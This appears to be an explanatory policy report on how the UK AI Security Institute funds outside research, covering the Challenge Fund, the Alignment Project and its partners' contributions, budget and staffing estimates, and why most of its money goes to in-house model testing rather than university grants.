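After becoming the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the Institute launched a £5 million Challenge Fund. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* says the Institute would lead the fund itself. Grants were again worth up to £200,000, with a minimum of £50,000, so the fund could pay for 25 to 100 projects.

The AI Security Institute's *AISI Challenge Fund* had different rules on who could apply. It invited researchers at academic institutions, research bodies and non-profits in Britain and abroad, but did not include businesses. British universities no longer had to compete with companies, but they did have to compete with foreign universities.

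The AI Security Institute also had more say over the research. Applicants had to address one of its priority research areas and propose work that would not happen without the money. The Institute expected successful applicants to report progress against financial and other measures and to meet regularly with its staff. The awards were still grants, because researchers proposed their own projects within those areas. Hogarth could have used a similar arrangement in 2023 to get university research on a particular risk without specifying every test.

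Universities' share of the Challenge Fund is not known either. It is at most £5 million, the fund's total, some of which may have gone abroad or to non-profits.

It is also unclear whether the Challenge Fund's £5 million was entirely new. It is close to the £4.5 million the Institute had kept back for later phases of the Systemic Safety Grants, and the two schemes had the same maximum award. The Institute may have dropped the second phase of the grants and put the money into the Challenge Fund. No source connects the two, but adding £8.5 million to £5 million could count some of the money twice.

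Two other sums are easy to confuse with the fund:

- The Laboratory for AI Security Research started with £8 million of government money, according to Civil Service World's *Government launches Laboratory for AI Security Research*. Oxford and Queen's University Belfast were among its partners, and so was the Institute, but the £8 million was for the laboratory and was not part of the Institute's grants.
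- In October 2026 the Treasury announced a £25 million "challenge fund" for companies and others working on AI and cyber security. This is part of a new National Cyber Shield, and has no known connection to the Institute's fund.

### The Alignment Project

The Institute's largest scheme, the Alignment Project, funds research on alignment, which means making AI systems reliably do what people intend. The government announced the scheme in the summer of 2025. On 20 February 2026 it announced the first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries, and said that more than £27 million was available. These figures come from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, which also announced a second round for summer 2026.

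Some of the £27 million came from outside the British government. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Microsoft also contributed, as did others whose individual sums are not known. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* lists Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research among the project's supporters. It also lists UKRI and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk research. Any money from those two came from British taxpayers, but not from the Institute's budget.

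Without OpenAI's contribution, the total is about £21.4 million. The Institute's share must be smaller, because Microsoft and the others also contributed. Some supporters may have given computing time instead of cash, since the project offers researchers computing power and mentoring as well as grants. Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing power, is an obvious candidate.

If the first 60 projects had received all £27 million, the average award would have been £450,000. The average was probably lower, because the government still had a second round to fund, but the grants could still have been much larger than those in the two earlier schemes.

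The Institute's Systemic Safety Grants paid outsiders to study AI's effects on society while its own staff concentrated on testing models. By 2026 the Institute was giving grants for research on alignment, one of the areas its own researchers work on. The Taskforce is not known to have given grants for work so close to that of its own researchers.

The companies' money raises a question about independence. Hogarth had argued in 2023 that AI companies should not mark their own homework, and the Institute now tests models from some of the companies that support its grants. Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, made a reasonable case for the arrangement, saying the hardest problems needed independent teams "testing different assumptions and approaches". A company cannot easily provide that by hiring more of its own staff. The project also has an expert advisory board that includes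 Yoshua Bengio. But a university group that depends on the fund may hesitate to publish findings that embarrass one of its backers.

| Scheme | Size announced | Partners' money | Who could apply | Awards | Most that universities could receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic Safety Grants, first phase | £4 million | None identified | UK universities, businesses, civil society organisations and government bodies | 20 | £4 million |
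| Challenge Fund | £5 million | None identified | Universities, research bodies and non-profits, in the UK and abroad | Number not known | £5 million |
| Alignment Project | Over £27 million | £5.6 million from OpenAI; other sums not known | Researchers in the UK and abroad | 60 in the first round | About £27 million |

The last column adds up to about £36 million, of which at most £30.4 million was public money. British universities must have received less, because the Alignment Project also funded research in other countries.

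The government may add to these schemes. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (12 October 2026) says the government will give details in the coming months of support for AI verification, which means checking companies' claims about how they developed and tested their systems. It does not give a sum.

Twelve days later, in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the government announced another £120 million for the Institute, nearly two years' funding at £66 million a year. The Treasury said the money was for testing, research and technical standards, so some of it could become grants, but how much is unclear.

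### The grants and the Institute's budget

The table shows the grants alongside the Institute's funding up to 2025–26. The Institute's finances are not much easier to follow in the accounts than the Taskforce's were.

| Financial year | Institute's funding | Outturn | Research grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | About £34 million (estimated), shared with the Taskforce | No known figure | None identified |
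| 2024–25 | About £66 million (estimated) | No known figure | £0 to £0.7 million spent (estimated), on the first Systemic Safety Grants |
| 2025–26 | £66 million (budgeted, if the website's figure applies to this year) | No known figure | £3.3 million to £4 million spent on the Systemic Safety Grants (estimated), plus unknown amounts from the Challenge Fund and the Alignment Project |

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's total funding for 2025–26 was £15.1 billion, according to its *Performance report* (2025). The Institute's £66 million is about 0.4% of that, so accounts can easily include it under a larger heading without listing it separately.

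DSIT lists changes to the Institute's funding under its digital and media heading, not under science. Consistent with this, the Institute does not appear in the breakdown of science and research spending that Ian Murray (2026) gave Parliament in *Research and Science*. The breakdown covers the core department's £2.05 billion of capital spending in 2024–25 and lists nine items, including the Royal Society, the UK Space Agency and Britain's membership of Horizon Europe.

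In June 2026 the Institute's website gave one figure for grants, saying the Institute could "mobilize" more than £15 million. The word "mobilize" may cover partners' money as well as the Institute's own. The figure may also have been out of date, since the Alignment Project alone had more than £27 million by then.

These sums give a rough range for the Institute's annual spending on grants. Spread over three years, £15 million would be £5 million a year, or about 8% of its budget, and £30.4 million would be about £10 million a year, or 15%. The second figure is too high because it includes Alignment Project money from funders other than the Institute and OpenAI. Universities' share of the budget must be lower still, unless they received all the grant money.

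Staff probably cost more. By the end of 2025–26 the Institute had more than 100 technical staff. At the rates estimated for 2023–24, 100 researchers would cost £10.7 million to £17.1 million a year, or 16% to 26% of £66 million. Computing, contracts, other staff and overheads would have to account for most of the rest, but there is no published breakdown.

The grants also received little attention in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026). In it, the permanent secretary, Emran Mian, reported that the Institute had tested more than 30 advanced models, secured access agreements with the main developers and published its first report on trends in frontier AI. He also mentioned its staff and its testing software, but not the grants, although the government had announced the first 60 from the Alignment Project less than six weeks before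 the end of the reporting year.

Universities can get far more from other parts of government. *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost* (Saran, 2026) reports a June 2026 award to AI laboratories at the two universities. The £60 million was 15 times the first phase of the Systemic Safety Grants and nearly as much as the Institute's annual budget.

### What the Institute kept and what it changed

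Like the Taskforce, the Institute preferred to employ its own researchers. Its technical team grew from about 14 in the autumn of 2023 to over 30 in May 2024 and more than 100 by March 2026. In November 2024, Oliver Ilott, then the Institute's director, and Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, wrote in *Our First Year* that the team had spent thousands of hours building tests and had evaluated 16 models in its first 12 months.

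The Institute also kept its priority access to computing, which the website describes as more than £1.5 billion of computing power in the AIRR and the exascale programme. That figure is for the machines as a whole, and the Institute uses only part of their time, so the figure should not be added to the £66 million.

There is less evidence on contracts after January 2024. The Institute was still hiring outside evaluators that August, when Imperial College Projects won the contract for a biology trial. By the end of its first year, according to Ilott and Leung, it also had an open call for collaborators and a bounty for new evaluations and "agent scaffolding", the software that lets a model use tools and carry out a task in several steps. One advantage of a bounty over a contract for a small university group is that the group does not have to persuade officials in advance that nobody else could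 do the work, but it has to pay its own costs until it wins.

The Institute also released Inspect, its free platform for running evaluations, and added dozens of ready-made tests in November 2024. Universities can use these without applying. The software does not fund researchers' salaries, but it saves research groups the months they might otherwise spend writing their own testing software.

Grants were the biggest change for universities, since the Taskforce is not known to have made any.

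### Whether the Taskforce or the mission explains the pattern

The Institute's mission better explains why most of its money did not go to grants, though the Taskforce's short life is the better explanation for the lack of any known grants in 2023.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but did not release it to the public, because it feared the model could find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks. The Star reports that the Institute was the only government organisation outside the United States with access to test the model, and that it released its findings six days after the announcement. A university could not have done this with a research grant unless it already had trained staff, secure computers and Anthropic's permission. Any institute with this job would need a large team of its own, whether or not a taskforce had come before it.

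But the mission did not rule out grants. Ilott and Leung said the Institute's purpose was to help governments understand the safety of advanced AI through evidence, which is very close to what Hogarth had wanted from the Taskforce. They still wanted other people to do "orders of magnitude more research". Hogarth chaired both bodies, and Donelan launched the Taskforce and announced the first grants, so it seems unlikely that either had objected to grants in principle.

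The team's circumstances had changed more than its aims. In 2023 Hogarth had a summit to prepare for, a very small team and probably no budget beyond March 2025. By May 2024 the summit was over, the team had doubled, and DSIT had promised funding for the rest of the decade. UKRI also helped run the first competition, so the Institute could begin without building a grants office. It could have made the same arrangement somewhat earlier, since six months passed between the Institute's creation and Donelan's announcement.

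The strongest counterargument is that the Institute inherited its researchers, chair and advisers from the Taskforce, and organisations often keep doing what their first staff were good at. Its preference for testing models itself could partly be a habit from 2023. This is difficult to rule out because the Institute also inherited its mission from the Taskforce. Comparing it with a similar institute abroad that had no such predecessor would be a better test.

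Events after February 2025 provide weaker evidence that universities can do security work. Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee that the Institute would focus on the most serious risks, including weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The Institute then opened the Challenge Fund to academics in the UK and abroad, and later launched a much larger scheme for alignment, whereas grants should have shrunk if security work were unsuitable for universities. Secrecy evidently limits some of what universities can do for the Institute, but leaves plenty of research that the Institute is willing to fund.

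The Institute may find it harder to run joint schemes with UKRI. In July 2026 Andy Burnham's government decided to disband DSIT, which had been responsible for both bodies. A minister told the Lords that the Institute would join the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, while UKRI and its £9.22 billion research budget would go to a new business and science department, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*. The crossbench peer Lionel Tarassenko warned that any such reorganisation would take 12 months, and asked for assurances that the Institute could keep up its momentum. The Institute led the Challenge Fund itself, so it can probably continue to award grants without UKRI, but it would have to find staff to assess applications.
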